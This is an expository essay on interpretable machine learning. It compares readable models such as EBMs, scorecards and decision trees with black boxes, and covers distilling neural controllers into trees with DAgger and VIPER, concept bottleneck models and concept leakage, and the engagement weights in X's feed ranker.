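*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested models on 88,413 survey respondents. On one version of the data, the EBM had an AUC of 0.8430, XGBoost 0.8430, an ordinary neural network 0.8432 and CatBoost 0.8439. The comparison also included the newest kind of tabular network, which its makers train once on a great many tables and which then takes the records of a new table as input, with no further training. One of these, TabICL, scored 0.8440. It needed 19 minutes on a graphics processor for predictions that took the EBM a tenth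 of a second. Another, TabPFN v2, scored 0.0042 below the EBM, which the study attributes to giving it only a sample of the records. (Such networks can also produce readable models. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) mentions GAMformer, which estimates all the curves of an additive model in a single pass.)

That is one noisy health survey, the kind of data on which simple models ought to do well. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) covers 40 datasets and reports a mean AUC of 0.9188 for the EBM, 0.9174 for LightGBM and 0.9168 for XGBoost. However, the EBM's lead comes from the 16 synthetic datasets. On the 24 real ones, its mean, calculated from the published averages, is about 0.908, against 0.909 for LightGBM, which I'd call a draw.

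In some studies, simpler models were less accurate. Selbæk and Hammer measured an AUC of 0.917 for their black-box model and 0.900 for an additive model made of smooth curves, and they consider the difference real. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network designed to be readable. It outperformed simpler readable models on nearly every dataset and was level with XGBoost or slightly below it.

The choice of readable model also matters a great deal. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, EBMs were clearly ahead on the 137 regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number, and plain linear models were near the bottom. The EBM's lead was slight on the classification datasets. The paper does not include a black box for comparison.

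These results support the claim, to within a point or two of AUC, for EBMs on ordinary tabular data, but not for readable models in general.

### Images, text and sound

These models suit tables because a column means the same thing in every row. In photographs, the pixel at row 40, column 12 may show fur in one picture and sky in another, and moving a cat slightly to the left changes nearly every input without changing the answer. Fitting a curve to each pixel is therefore almost useless. The same is true for the fifth word of a sentence or the thousandth sample of a recording.

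Putting a signal into a table doesn't make a model of it much easier to audit. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) includes a dataset for detecting epileptic seizures whose 178 columns are successive readings of the brain's electrical activity. The EBM's AUC of 0.991 was close to LightGBM's 0.996. But each of its curves describes the voltage at one of 178 arbitrary moments, so an auditor could study them all and learn very little about seizures.

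### How accuracy falls as models shrink

An auditor can read an EBM one curve at a time, but the whole model can be very large. Krishnamoorthy counted the conditions an auditor would have to read in each type of model and averaged the counts over 12 mostly clinical datasets. RuleFit is a weighted sum of yes-or-no rules taken from trees, and RPTE is Krishnamoorthy's own method.

| Model | Mean AUC | Conditions in the whole model, mean | Median | Conditions per prediction, mean |
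|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.853 | 13,597 | 514 | 28.7 |
| XGBoost | 0.838 | 1,773 | 1,034 | 279.2 |
| Random forest | 0.837 | 8,759 | 4,844 | 341.7 |
| LightGBM | 0.836 | 3,244 | 1,245 | 317.5 |
| RuleFit | 0.831 | 78 | 68 | 78.1 |
| RPTE | 0.830 | 72 | 37 | 30.0 |

RPTE grows a few shallow trees and allows each measurement to appear in only one of them. It then discards the trees' original output values and refits them all at once, with a penalty that sets many to zero. The resulting model has about 4% as many conditions as XGBoost, and its AUC is 0.008 lower. RuleFit does about as well at about the same size, but its rules can overlap, so one may raise a prediction while another lowers it. RPTE doesn't entirely avoid overlap either, because terms outside the trees may reuse a measurement. Forbidding that as well lowered the mean AUC to 0.813.

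These accuracy figures call for some caution because nine of the datasets have fewer than 310 records, and on one with 88 patients every model did worse than chance. The count of conditions overstates how hard the EBM is to read, since it treats every small step in a curve as a separate condition, whereas a person can take in a plotted curve at a glance. Krishnamoorthy acknowledges that counting conditions doesn't measure how hard they are to understand.

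An EBM with fewer features is easier to read. Schwartz and colleagues trained XGBoost on data from Lending Club, an American lender, used SHAP to rank the features, and then trained an EBM on only the top ten. This removed 88.5% of the features, and the EBM performed comparably to the full XGBoost model.

Restricting the weights to whole-number points reduces accuracy more. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) compared methods on eight hospital prediction tasks. Decision trees had a mean AUC of 0.73, and logistic regression, a weighted sum with decimal weights, had 0.72. FasterRisk and RiskSLIM, which use whole-number points, had 0.68 and 0.66. The paper's own method had 0.71, using checklists on which every condition is worth one point. In this method, a language model proposes clinically sensible conditions,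 which are then checked against the data. For example, one condition on a checklist for cystic fibrosis is a fall of at least 15% in lung function from the patient's best in five years. Better features seem to have recovered most of the accuracy lost by using cruder weights.

Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, measured how much performance a model loses at each step of simplification. They started from a fitted equation that multiplies features together, each raised to some power, which amounts to a weighted sum of the features' logarithms. They *pruned* it by dropping the features with the smallest powers. They then made three versions of the pruned equation: one that keeps only the sign of each power, a scorecard that turns each feature into a yes-or-no condition worth one to five points, and a tally in which every condition counts equally. The scores below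 are areas under the precision-recall curve, a measure suited to rare events. Random guessing scores roughly the share of positive cases, given in brackets.

| Dataset | Full | Pruned | Signs only | Scorecard | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan default (10.1%) | 0.886 | 0.885 | 0.642 | 0.329 | 0.300 |
| Account fraud (9.4%) | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.639 | 0.333 | 0.291 |
| Credit default (22.1%) | 0.380 | 0.377 | 0.381 | 0.303 | 0.334 |
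| Card fraud (0.17%) | 0.677 | 0.675 | 0.621 | 0.018 | 0.017 |

Pruning barely reduces accuracy, even though it cuts one version of the loan model from 42 features to seven. The larger loss comes from turning measurements into yes-or-no conditions. Part of that loss occurs because the method splits each feature at its median instead of searching for a good cut-off, so a scorecard from FasterRisk would probably do better. On card fraud, where the features are anonymous combinations of the original measurements, the scorecard performs close to chance.

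The short versions are still worth reading. Six of the seven features in the loan rule, such as the size of the last payment and the interest received so far, exist only after the bank has made the loan. The model might help monitor existing loans, but its excellent score is no evidence that it can decide whom to lend to.

Simplification can introduce a fault, as it did with the account fraud rule. In the fitted equation, the customer's recorded sex is raised to the power 0.01, so switching it changes the score by about 7%, while the number of accounts sharing an internet address can change it 48-fold. The scorecard gives every feature at least one point. It gives 5 points for a much-shared address, 2 for a much-shared device, 1 for one of the two sexes and 1 for a small purchase, and flags an account at 8. When the address and device are both widely shared and the purchase is large, the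 customer's sex determines whether the account is flagged. The tally requires all four conditions, so it can never flag a customer of the other sex.

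## Controllers learned as linear rules and trees, or copied from neural networks

A controller's mistake changes the state from which it makes its next decision, whereas a scorecard's misjudgment of one patient does not affect the next patient. If a heating controller switches off too early, the room will be colder half an hour later. If none of the controller's training records contains a room that cold, its next decision will be little better than a guess.

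This matters for readable controllers because engineers often make them by distilling a neural network (the *teacher*) into a small model that copies it (the *student*).

### Behaviour cloning

The simplest kind of distillation is *behaviour cloning*. The teacher controls the system while a program records each state and the teacher's action, and the student learns from these records as any classifier would.

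Suppose the student picks a wrong action in 1% of familiar states, and that a single wrong action leads to unfamiliar states from which it never recovers. A classifier with this error rate makes an average of one mistake in 100 cases, but the student spends an average of about 37 of its first 100 steps off course, because an early mistake spoils every step after it. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% reduces this to about 5 steps in 100, but doubling the run to 200 steps nearly quadruples the number of off-course steps, to about 19.

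Real controllers sometimes recover, but the student can't learn how from the records. A good teacher never lets a room fall to 12 °C, so no record contains such a room. The heating tree that leaves a 12 °C room unheated on a sunny day could therefore match every record.

### DAgger

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is a method by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell for collecting the missing records:

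1. Run the teacher, record its states and actions, and fit a first student to them.
2. Run the student and record the states it reaches.
3. Feed those states to the teacher, and add each state with the teacher's action to the existing records.
4. Fit a new student to all the records and return to step 2.

If an early student lets the room cool to 12 °C, the teacher labels that state "heat", and the next student learns from that example.

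Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, copied a large network with decision trees in six simulated tasks. In the last three, the controller drives one car among simulated human drivers and tries to keep the traffic flowing. The figures are average rewards, and higher is better:

| Task | Cloned tree | DAgger tree | Network |
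|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 155.0 | 776.6 | 1000.0 |
| Landing a spacecraft | −285.5 | 184.7 | 298.5 |
| Staying in a curving lane | −359.0 | 395.2 | 478.2 |
| Single-lane ring road | 123.2 | 121.5 | 121.7 |
| Multi-lane ring road | 503.2 | 1249.4 | 1011.9 |
| Figure-of-eight road | 831.1 | 1113.8 | 1104.3 |

Cloning failed badly on the first three tasks, although most of the cloned trees had 256 leaves and the DAgger trees had at most 32. The extra leaves didn't make up for training on records of the wrong states. On the single-lane ring road, cloning did as well as any other method, so errors don't compound in every environment. Kohler and colleagues, whose MountainCar controller appeared earlier, also found that DAgger did better than cloning on classic control exercises and simulated robots.

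DAgger requires a teacher that can label any state with an action. A neural network can do this, but it may have had little training in the unusual states that an inaccurate student reaches. In those states, the student learns to copy unreliable actions.

### VIPER

DAgger also counts all mistakes equally, although some cost far more than others. In 2018, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, set out why this matters. DAgger's guarantee has roughly the form

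student's cost ≤ teacher's cost + u × T × ε + a small remainder

where T is the number of steps, ε is the student's error on the collected records, and u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can always repair the damage within a step or two, u is small and the losses grow in proportion to T. If one wrong action drops the pole and ends the run, u can be as large as T, and the bound grows with T² again.

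Their paper gives an example in which the student that agrees more often with the teacher is the worse controller. The teacher walks left along a corridor and then steps down to collect a large reward. A student that always goes left agrees with the teacher almost everywhere, but it misses the step down and gets no reward. A student that always goes right disagrees with the teacher for much of the way, but reaches a slightly smaller reward at the other end.

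VIPER, the paper's method, follows DAgger's loop but gives each recorded state a weight:

weight(s) = V(s) − lowest Q(s, a)

V(s) is the total reward expected from state s if the teacher chooses every action. Q(s, a) is the total expected if the controller first takes action a and the teacher chooses every action after that. V(s) minus the lowest Q(s, a) is the expected reward lost by taking the worst available action once.

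Suppose a controller can only switch the heating on or off. On a mild afternoon, the teacher leaves the heating off, and V is −4. Switching it on for half an hour would waste a little electricity and give −4.1, so the weight is 0.1. On a freezing night, the pipes are just above 0 °C, the teacher turns the heating on, and V is −10. Leaving it off for half an hour would burst the pipes and give −60, so the weight is 50.

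Suppose the records contain 5,000 such afternoons and ten such nights. A tree that always answers "off" agrees with the teacher in 99.8% of them. VIPER draws a new training set from the records, choosing each with a probability proportional to its weight, so a given freezing night is 500 times as likely to be drawn as a given mild afternoon. The afternoons have a total weight of 5,000 × 0.1 = 500 and the nights 10 × 50 = 500, so about half of the new training set consists of freezing nights. "Off" is now wrong about half the time, and the program that builds the tree can reduce its error by adding a question about the pipes.

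The weight depends on the worst action, even when the student confuses the right action with a different one. If the heat pump also had a half-power setting that was nearly as good on the freezing night, confusing half power with full power would count as heavily as switching the pump off. Some teachers output only a probability for each action and no Q, so VIPER uses the logarithm of that probability instead. This measures how strongly the network prefers one action to another, but a network can have a strong preference even when the choice hardly matters. Weighting also can't help if the simulation never included a freezing night.

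Bastani and colleagues prove a better guarantee than DAgger's, in which the factor u disappears and the weighted error accounts for how much each mistake matters. The proof requires a kind of loss that decision trees don't have, so VIPER itself is a heuristic based on the theory. In their tests, VIPER's trees played the video game Pong perfectly from the positions of the ball and paddles, and were about a tenth the size of DAgger's. They had fewer than 1,000 nodes (questions and leaves together), which was small enough for proving properties by computer, though a person would still struggle to read one.

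### Copying controllers that output numbers

VIPER chooses from a list of actions, but many controllers output a number, such as a water temperature or a steering angle. An ordinary tree can produce only as many different numbers as it has leaves. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) puts a small linear formula in each leaf. Its trees are also *oblique*, meaning that a question can compare a weighted sum of several features with a threshold. One question can therefore represent a slanted boundary between two actions, which an ordinary tree would need many questions to approximate.

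The method clusters the states that the teacher visited and samples around the cluster centres with some random noise, so that the most crowded regions don't dominate. It fits a tree, merges neighbouring leaves when one formula serves both, and repeats the process in a DAgger loop. For a version of MountainCar in which the engine's push can take any strength, the result is two rules with the formulas

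push = 0.8x + 0.4

push = 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9

and three linear conditions that determine which formula applies. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues report that these rules perform as well as the network. Here x and v are position and velocity rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so the first formula is always positive and the second always negative. One rule always pushes right and the other always pushes left, whatever the weights suggest about gentle adjustments. An auditor who wants to know when the car changes direction has to read the conditions.

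Across nine tasks, ORCAID's models earned about as much reward as the other small models, or more, and were usually smaller. But a smaller copying error did not always lead to a higher reward. Ordinary trees and some other copies did poorly on a task with two pendulums balanced end to end because, according to the paper, small deviations greatly affect the balance. The average error over recorded states is a poor guide to what happens when all the errors push the same way.

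### Training a small controller directly

A student much simpler than its teacher has another disadvantage. A decision tree with only three questions, for example, may use them to reproduce teacher behavior that earns no reward. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) argues that the best small controller may behave quite differently from the best large one, so it makes sense to search for the small one directly.

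In 2018, Mania, Guy and Recht trained linear controllers for simulated robots with a crude method, random search, and found it competitive with other reinforcement learning methods. This kind of search adds small random numbers to the weights and runs the controller, then subtracts the same numbers from the original weights and runs it again. It moves the weights towards whichever version received more reward. A linear rule for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 measurements and six motors, has 102 weights before any constants. An auditor can read from these weights how each motor responds to each measurement, but could hardly picture how the robot would run.

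Trees are harder to train this way, and also by gradient descent, which improves neural networks through many tiny adjustments. Moving a threshold from 20.5 to 20.6 °C changes nothing in most states and reverses the answer in a few, so there is rarely a slope to follow. A common remedy is a *soft tree*, in which each question computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ − b)))

and sends a share p of the decision down one branch and the rest down the other. The number α controls how abrupt the question is. Soft trees train well but are unreadable, since every question involves every feature and every leaf contributes to every action. Engineers therefore used to convert them after training by keeping only the largest weight in each question and making the answer a plain yes or no. In the tests by Paleja and colleagues, a soft tree earned the full 1000 on the pole task, and its converted version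 earned 5.

Their own design, interpretable continuous control trees (ICCTs), performs this conversion at every step of training. The paper works through one question with features (2, 3), weights (2, 1), b = 1 and α = 1. The first weight is larger, so the program keeps only the first feature. The sum becomes 2 × 2 − 1 = 3 and p is 0.95, which the program turns into a definite yes. In the finished tree, this question reads "is x₁ above 0.5?". The program uses the definite answer to choose the action, so the controller that earns the reward in training is the same one that people will read. It adjusts the weights as if it had used the soft version, so it still has a slope to follow.

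Each leaf of an ICCT contains a linear formula that uses only a few features. With two features per leaf, ICCTs scored 1000 on the pole task, 258.4 on the spacecraft and 458.5 on lane-keeping, without a teacher. They beat the DAgger trees on five of the six tasks, one of them narrowly, and lost on the figure-of-eight road.

The paper's headline claims are an improvement of up to 33% in driving and 300 to 600 times fewer parameters than deep networks. Both come from the multi-lane ring road, where the best ICCT scored 1280.8, about 33% more than the average of the three networks in the comparison. That average includes a deliberately tiny network that did very badly. The best network scored 1239.5, and the ICCT beat it by about 3%. The reduction in parameters is relative to the largest network, which had 83,458. The best network had 3,266, which is 12 to 23 times as many as the ICCTs with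 one to three features per leaf. These are still good results for a model with 16 leaves, since it seems to have lost no performance compared with the best network.

The thesis *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) also keeps each question in its trees to one feature throughout training, so the trees need no later conversion that could lose information. It uses them in two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C.

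### Searching for the best small tree

If the environment has a finite number of states and the engineer knows every transition probability, a computer can search for a good tree without gradients. SPOT, the method of Xiong and colleagues, starts with some controller and computes the value of every state under it. It then searches for the tree that chooses the best next actions given those values, recomputes the values, and repeats. Each search rules out whole groups of trees at once, as RiskSLIM does with scorecards. SPOT is guaranteed to find an optimal controller only if some tree of the permitted size is optimal.

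Xiong and colleagues compared SPOT with OMDT, an earlier exact method, on nine environments of 256 to 7,958 states. Every tree had at most three questions on any path, and each method had an hour to run. SPOT scored higher on five environments and lower on four. When it started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes, it won five, tied one and lost three, so the paper's claim that this version "consistently outperforms" OMDT is too strong. Its largest gain, 1,202%, is a rise from 0.049 to 0.638 on a scale where the best result in the comparison is 1. That is a real improvement, but the percentage is so large mostly because OMDT's score was so low.

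One of SPOT's trees controls a tiger chasing an antelope on a five-by-five grid, and covers all 625 states with eight rules. According to the paper's commentary, in open areas the tiger moves up when it is below its prey and down when it is above. But the conditions printed beside the commentary test only the tiger's row, so a tiger in the second row from the bottom moves up even if the antelope is directly beneath it. Readers can find this mismatch only by checking the tree itself.

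*dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) lets the engineer set a limit, ε, on how much performance the tree may lose. The tool first computes the best achievable value from the starting state. It then sets aside states in which the decision doesn't matter, for example because the controller never reaches them or because even the worst choices would lower the chance of success by less than ε. It builds a tree for the remaining states and prunes it, and a separate program checks that the total loss is no more than ε.

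In their example, a robot on a hillside must reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and every move has a 10% chance of sliding it south. A tree for the complete optimal controller has 33 nodes. Leaving out irrelevant states reduces the tree to 21 nodes with no loss. Allowing the chance of success to fall by 0.001 reduces it to five nodes, which amount to "go up to the edge, then right to the edge, then down".

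With ε at 0.01, the tool found trees of at most 15 nodes for 30 of 38 benchmark problems. Eighteen of those trees had a single node, which always takes one particular action, or a random one where that action isn't available. An earlier tool had needed 171,373 nodes for one problem, about processes competing for a shared resource. Every choice in that problem eventually leads to the goal, so the choices in the larger tree didn't affect the result.

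An auditor can learn something about the environment from a tree that small, but only as it relates to the stated goal. If the goal is to succeed eventually, the tree may ignore choices that determine how long success takes. The tolerance also needs care, because when failure means hitting an obstacle, ε = 0.01 permits one additional collision per hundred runs.

### Pruning a tree after copying

An engineer can shorten a tree without a complete model of the environment by removing nodes and testing the result. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, distilled neural networks into trees of up to 1,024 leaves and then pruned them. Their method counts how often the controller uses each node, removes a batch of the least-used nodes, and runs the shortened tree to measure its reward. If the reward falls too far, the method restores the batch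 and tries removing each half separately.

The copies varied in quality even before pruning. On HalfCheetah the tree scored 5,023 to the network's 8,898, and on a walking robot it scored 1,815 to the network's 3,917. On one version of the spacecraft task the tree outscored the network, 233 to 149. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network may have been overfitted.

On another version of that task, where a score of 200 counts as solved, pruning had an uneven effect:

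| Leaves | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 |
| 126 | 163.5 |
| 116 | 137.9 |
| 33 | 194.1 |
| 32 | 206.4 |
| 31 | 168.2 |

The tree with 32 leaves has the best average score, 206, but the reported spread around each of these averages is at least 90 points. The best of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one, so the tree needs a fresh set of test runs before anyone relies on that score to deploy it.

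Pruning by use can also remove rarely used but crucial nodes, a risk that VIPER's weights address. The question about freezing pipes may come up on only ten nights a year, so it is a prime candidate for removal. Ringer and Tokic recognise this risk and measure the reward after each cut, but that would reveal the harm from removing the freezing question only if the test runs include a freezing night.

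### Reward against readability

To compare which kind of small controller loses the least performance, Kohler and colleagues distilled about 40,000 controllers from existing neural networks, using cloning, DAgger and a version of DAgger with VIPER's weights. The controllers were linear rules, ordinary trees, oblique trees and small neural networks. Most of the runs were on classic tasks such as MountainCar, about 5,000 were on simulated robots, and only 400 were on Atari games.

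To compare readability without recruiting readers, they rewrote every controller as a plain Python program with each operation written out. The time the program takes to choose an action is a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and its size in bytes is a proxy for the effort of reading the whole model. These two measures correspond to the two parts of Lipton's simulatability. Writing out the operations was necessary because controllers of very different sizes scored nearly the same when run through an ordinary software library.

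Trees were more readable than neural networks when readability was measured by time, which agrees with earlier user studies. When it was measured by program size, a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters. No kind of controller had the best balance of reward and readability on every task, since a small neural network was best on the spacecraft task and a tree was best on Pong.

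The study found fairly readable controllers that solved Pong, which has 20 state features, and HalfCheetah, which has 17, but none that solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 state features and 18 actions. The Atari games supplied the positions of objects, so the students did not have to find them in the picture. The Seaquest result is discouraging for readable controllers, but it is limited. The study used trees of at most 128 nodes and networks of at most two layers of 16 units, and it made far fewer attempts on the Atari games than on the other tasks. It also didn't train any small controller directly, as an ICCT does.

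Running time and size in bytes are also only rough substitutes for a reader's effort. A person finds it harder to multiply −0.437 by 30.830 than to check whether a room is below 20.5 °C, while a processor does both about as easily. Neither measure covers Lipton's decomposability, since a program can be fast and short even if its features mean nothing to a reader.

### What an audit of the copy covers

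If the neural network still controls the heat pump after being distilled into a tree, an audit of the tree covers the network only in states where both give the same output. In other states, the network may have faults that nobody could find by reading the tree.

The straightforward solution is to deploy the tree. The network then no longer controls the house, and its errors matter only where the tree has copied them. The tree may earn less reward than the network. The loss was negligible for MountainCar and about 44% for HalfCheetah.

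If the network performs too well to be replaced by its copy, the auditor needs a limit on how often the two disagree. If the auditor compares them in 3,000 states drawn at random from the network's own operation and finds no disagreement, the auditor can be 95% confident that they disagree in less than 0.1% of such states. A controller that decides every half hour makes 17,520 decisions a year, so this still allows about 17 disagreements a year, and the freezing night could be one of them. Successive states also resemble each other, so 3,000 half-hours in a row provide much weaker evidence than 3,000 independent samples. The states that DAgger collected are unsuitable for the comparison because most of them come from running students rather than the network.

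A limit on lost reward, such as the one dtControl 2+ε guarantees, doesn't make a tree an accurate description of another controller with a similar score. In the corridor example, the student that goes right earns almost as much as the teacher, but an auditor who read the student would be wrong about which way the teacher goes. The guarantee is still a good reason to deploy the tree itself.

A copy can still suggest where an auditor should look. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues took rules from their copies, mirrored them (so that a response to leaning left became a response to leaning right), and forced the original network to follow the mirrored rules in the matching states. If the reward rose, the network had a weakness in those states. On the double pendulum, 38% of the attempts found an improvement, and the largest improvement was 5%. This evidence comes from running the original network, so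 it holds even if the copy is inaccurate.

When the outputs are numerical, engineers can also limit how far the network departs from the tree. For example, the network could choose any water temperature within 2 °C of the tree's setting, with the software cutting off anything beyond that. Allowing no departure would make the network useless, since following the tree whenever the two disagree always gives the tree's action. With the 2 °C limit, an auditor who reads the tree knows the water temperature to within 2 °C in every state, including states that nobody has tested. The auditor would still have to work out what the house does after a month of settings that are all 2 °C too high.

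## Readable weights on top of learned features

Weighted sums and small trees are readable only if their inputs mean something to a person, and images and text don't supply such inputs directly. A common solution is to have a neural network compute a few *concepts*, which are features that people have names for, and a simple model combine them. A model that must decide from concepts alone is a *concept bottleneck model*.

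Suppose a network uses a camera to detect whether a living-room window is open, and a short rule switches the heating off if it is. An auditor can read the rule in seconds. But if the curtains were drawn back in most of the training pictures of open windows, the network may have learned to detect open curtains instead. The heating would then go off in winter whenever someone opened the curtains. Reading the rule wouldn't reveal the fault, because the rule is sensible but relies on a feature that doesn't measure what it is named for.

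### Pong played through named concepts

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built controllers of this kind for nine Atari games. One was Pong, in which two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, and a player scores when the opponent misses. Each decision passes through three stages:

1. **Objects.** A list gives each object's type, size, colour, orientation, and position now and one frame earlier.
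2. **Relations.** Fixed formulas turn the list into quantities such as the ball's speed or the vertical distance between the ball and a paddle.
3. **Action.** A decision tree chooses a move from these quantities.

To make the tree, the team trained a small neural network by reinforcement learning for 20 million frames and distilled it with VIPER.

Only the third stage involved learning. The object descriptions came from OCAtari, a program that reads them almost perfectly from the game's memory. The results therefore show what a controller does with accurate concepts, but not whether a network could have learned those concepts from the screen.

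When the team traced the tree's path for one state of Pong, they found that the decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and that the controller largely ignored the ball. They then found that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, sampled every ten frames, the two heights had a correlation of 0.996. That implies a variance inflation factor of about 125, so it is hard to tell from records of ordinary play whether a controller relies on the ball's position or the opponent's. The paper suggests that the opponent's paddle may even have been the more reliable guide, because the ball flickers.

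To test this interpretation, the team altered the game in two ways. In one version the opponent plays as usual but is invisible, and in the other it stops moving after it returns the ball. With the opponent hidden, both the concept-based controllers and ordinary deep networks trained on pixels fell to the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that affect a network's decision, had looked reasonable for the deep networks, marking the ball and both paddles as relevant.

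Hiding the opponent is a slightly crude test because it also shows the controller a screen it has never seen. A failure proves that the controller needs the opponent's paddle, but the controller could be using the ball as well. The idle opponent is a cleaner test because every object stays visible and the only change is that the opponent's paddle no longer follows the ball.

The repair was to delete the opponent from the list of objects and train again. The new controller could play both ordinary Pong and the version with the invisible opponent. These are the scores in ordinary Pong, averaged over three training runs, where 21 is a perfect win:

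| Player | Average score |
|---|---|
| Concepts, opponent included | 17.2 |
| Concepts, opponent removed | 17.5 |
| Deep network on pixels | 16.4 |
| Human | 14.6 |
| Random play | −20.7 |

The first three scores differ by less than they vary between runs, so an auditor who looked only at scores would have had no reason to suspect a problem. Reading the tree revealed a weakness that even a large number of ordinary test games could not have revealed. It also suggested a test that exposed the same weakness in networks nobody could read.

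A second repair kept the opponent and added a reward for staying close to the ball's height. Controllers trained this way didn't rely on the opponent either. They also learned faster, because a beginner hit a winning shot about every 820 steps instead of every 2,230.

Repairs can also introduce faults. In a skiing game, the controller should steer the skier between pairs of flags, and the team first added a reward based on the skier's distance to the next two flags. The controller learned to stop between the flags and stay there, so the team had to add a reward for speed to get it moving again.

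Delfosse and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that their controllers perform at least on par with deep networks on all nine games. In Boxing, their controller scored 97.1 with all its concepts but 69.0 with concepts removed by hand, compared with 90.3 for the deep network. The deep networks were also weak baselines in some games. In Kangaroo, the network scored 790 and the guided controller 4,050, but the same team's network scored 13,297 on an older version of the game that doesn't randomly repeat actions. In Pong, the network's scores on the two versions differed only slightly.

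The choice of relations mattered more for the trees than for neural networks. Without the relations, the trees did worse on six games and the networks on only one. A network can subtract one position from another by itself, while an ordinary tree can only approximate the subtraction.

The team imitated a less reliable object detector by making the detector miss 5% of objects and shifting positions by random amounts, typically about three pixels. The neural versions of the controllers still learned about as well as they did without these errors on every game except Kangaroo.

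A learned detector's errors can be systematic. For example, a detector trained to find the ball in Pong might report the height of the opponent's paddle whenever the ball flickers, and still be right nearly all the time. Deleting the opponent from the feature list would then leave the opponent's position in the controller under the name "ball", and an auditor reading the decision tree would think the controller properly followed the ball.

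### Concept leakage

*Concept leakage* occurs when a named concept carries information that its name doesn't describe. It happens easily because most networks output a concept as a number between 0 and 1 instead of a plain yes or no, and the exact value can encode other information.

Suppose the engineer of the living-room camera wants to estimate how much heat the room needs, and trains the camera network and the last step together. The last step comes out as

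heat demand in kilowatts = 10 × (window open)

and the network gives these values:

| Situation | Value for "window open" | Estimated demand |
|---|---|---|
| Window closed, mild day | 0.1 | 1 kW |
| Window closed, snow outside | 0.4 | 4 kW |
| Window open, mild day | 0.6 | 6 kW |
| Window open, snow outside | 0.9 | 9 kW |

If an auditor counts every value above 0.5 as "open", the concept is correct in all four cases. Suppose the estimates are correct too. According to the formula, only the window matters, but the network adds 0.3 to the value whenever it detects snow. The outdoor temperature therefore changes the estimate by 3 kW without appearing in the formula.

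Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. If a resident tells the system on a mild day that the window is definitely open, the value changes from 0.6 to 1, and the estimate rises from a correct 6 kW to 10 kW.

One remedy is to pass only a yes or no to the last step. If the four situations are equally common, its best estimates are then 2.5 kW for a closed window and 7.5 kW for an open one, each of which is wrong by 1.5 kW every time. This error comes from limiting the concept to what its name says, and the obvious way to recover the lost accuracy is to add outdoor temperature as a separate, named feature. A yes or no also discards how uncertain the network is, and when a model has dozens of concepts, the pattern of the network's mistakes across them can still carry information.

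Training the concept separately reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. A network trained only to recognise open windows may give less confident outputs when the sun glares on the glass, and a last step fitted to those outputs can use the lower confidence as a measure of sunshine.

An auditor can test for leakage by holding the true label fixed. Among pictures in which the window really is open, the value for "window open" should not predict the outdoor temperature, but in the example it does so perfectly. The test requires labelled pictures, and the auditor has to think of checking outdoor temperature.

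Some designs openly include a channel for information that has no named meaning. Delfosse and colleagues describe an earlier concept-based controller with an optional layer that passes extra information to the part that chooses the action. They left such a layer out of their own design to keep the design understandable to people. An auditor of a model with such a channel needs to know how much the model's decisions change when the channel is switched off.

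### The feed ranker at X

The For You feed on X, formerly Twitter, comes from a hybrid on a far larger scale. For every candidate post, a neural network predicts how likely this viewer is to like it, reply to it, report it and so on. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) calls each of these predictions a *head*. The ranker combines them in a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(report) + …

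*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) distinguishes the predictions of what users will do from the weights, which are the platform's judgment of how much each reaction is worth.

Twitter published its code on 31 March 2023. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan considered the weights the most important part of the release, and noted that they weren't in the code. The company adjusts them often, so it stores them outside the code and had to publish them separately. According to the *Engagement Weight Calculator*, the main repository contains only placeholders of 0.0, and the documented values come from a second repository for training the models.

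Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reported that Twitter soon replaced the first list, which its engineers described as a leftover from the previous management. The revised list gives a like 0.5, a retweet 1.0, a reply 13.5, a reply that the post's author engages with 75, and a report about −369. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* puts a reply at 27 retweets, twice the ratio in the revised list. The revision may explain the difference.

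In January 2026, X released a new version of its algorithm in which a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, makes the predictions. PPC Land (2026) counted 15 predicted reactions and found that the release kept the weighted sum but omitted its numerical weights. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* also noted that the weights appeared to be missing. According to the newsletter Machine Learning At Scale, the May version contained a weighted sum of 22 actions.

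Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like") that the weights were published on 13 August 2026. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walkthrough of the new code, counts about sixty predictions. It lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for a copied link and −234 for a report. Social Media Today gives the same values for replies and copied links.

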